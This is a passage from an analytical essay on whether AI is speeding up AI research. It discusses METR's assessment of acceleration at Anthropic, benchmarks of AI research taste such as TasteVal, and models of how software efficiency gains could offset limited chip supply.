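In the third row, the laboratory does ten times as much thinking but progresses more slowly than before. The objection is strongest when the AGI is expensive. At $2,500 an hour, each copy takes about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of them could have run 850 copies of such an AGI, which would do the work of about 3,600 people on 40-hour weeks. At $50 an hour, the same hardware could have run 42,500 copies, enough to do the work of about 180,000 people.

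Judging by the last row, an expensive AGI might be better used to redesign experiments. An experiment that occupies 1,000 H100s for a week costs $420,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. If an AGI spent 20 hours redesigning it, at a cost of $50,000, and halved the computing it needed, the laboratory would save $210,000 on computing. Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and experiments "taste", and *TastyBench* describes it as a multiplier on computing because it lets them learn more from each chip.

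### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI.

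The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

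*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of improvement has doubled, it would still be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without that help.

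METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the objection about experiments. But outsiders can't check this finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic was also adding computing power throughout the period, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

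Motives are also a reason for some caution. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and rapid progress appeals to investors. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free tokens. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

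The index measures what Anthropic's best models can do, not how much it costs to run a model of a given ability. A more efficient algorithm can make a model more capable or cheaper to run, but a laboratory competing for the best model may use most of these gains to increase ability.

### Can AI choose better experiments?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can get more out of the computing used for experiments. They set eight open-ended problems like those in AI research. In each run, the model being tested planned experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent carried out the experiments, and it was the same for every model so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

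Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that reached the same score with half the compute counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

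With only eight problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The experiments were also small, since 40 hours on an H100 costs about $100. Developers can run larger experiments, and an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one.

In the same test, the quality of the models' final results improved less impressively, doubling about every 14.6 months with no change of trend in December 2025. One explanation is that newer models reach a good result much sooner but then stop finding improvements, as METR's agents did in the NanoGPT speedrun. If so, AI would save a laboratory a lot of computing on routine improvements but help less with the discoveries that follow.

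Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models the problems to work on, but choosing a problem is a large part of research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for agreement among the researchers themselves. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

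These weaknesses matter less for making an existing AGI cheaper than for inventing a new kind of AI. The goal of doing the same work with less computing is clear, and a program can measure the result. People could choose the research directions and leave the experiments to AI, but the people would then limit how fast the research went.

### How far software can make up for missing chips

Better software works on every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only as people buy new chips. In GATE, wear and obsolescence remove about 30 percent of chips a year. If nobody replaced them but software improved threefold a year, the amount of AI work the remaining chips could do would still more than double each year.

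The table shows how long AI workers would take to match all human work, starting with the AGI that costs $50 an hour and needs 20 H100s per copy. The world's chips could run 2 million copies of it today. Software has recently brought a threefold gain each year. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the yearly gain would be ninefold, because two years of improvement would fit into one.

| Growth of installed chips | No better software | Software 3 times better a year | Software 9 times better a year |
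|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips, old ones wear out | Never | 7.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Same number of chips | Never | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.8-fold a year | 10.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6.9 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |

With software improving threefold a year, slowing the growth of chips from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold adds only about seven months. Better software also reduces the need for new power stations. Twenty H100s use about 20 kilowatts, and after two years of threefold annual gains the same work would take a little over 2 kilowatts.

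Software can't improve forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computing. GATE lets users set a ceiling on software efficiency, and progress slows as software approaches it. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times today's efficiency and software starts out improving threefold a year. If the number of chips stayed fixed, AI workers would match human work after 15 years, compared with 5.7 without the ceiling. If installed chips grew 1.8-fold a year, it would take 4.6 years instead of 3.7. Software can make up for a few years of slow construction, but the ceiling could matter a lot if construction stopped permanently.

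Developers might also put the savings into larger models or AI research, which Genewein and colleagues point out could absorb much of the additional computing. In Davidson's model, AI that does software research takes up to about 20 percent of the world's computing. A developer might use its chips for the next round of research rather than rent them to an accountancy firm, so AGI could stay scarce for a while even after research had made it cheaper.

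Even unlimited AI workers would need factories, vehicles and tools to do much of the economy's work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that output would rise about sixfold if AI did all cognitive work but the world had no additional equipment. Spread over ten years, that is about 20 percent growth a year, enough to transform the economy. Jones and Tonetti's figure, a total rise of 19 percent, would mean less than 2 percent a year over the same period. Davidson's guess is higher partly because he counts the mental part of manual jobs as cognitive work, and partly because he assumes that plentiful work of one kind can more easily make up for a shortage of another.
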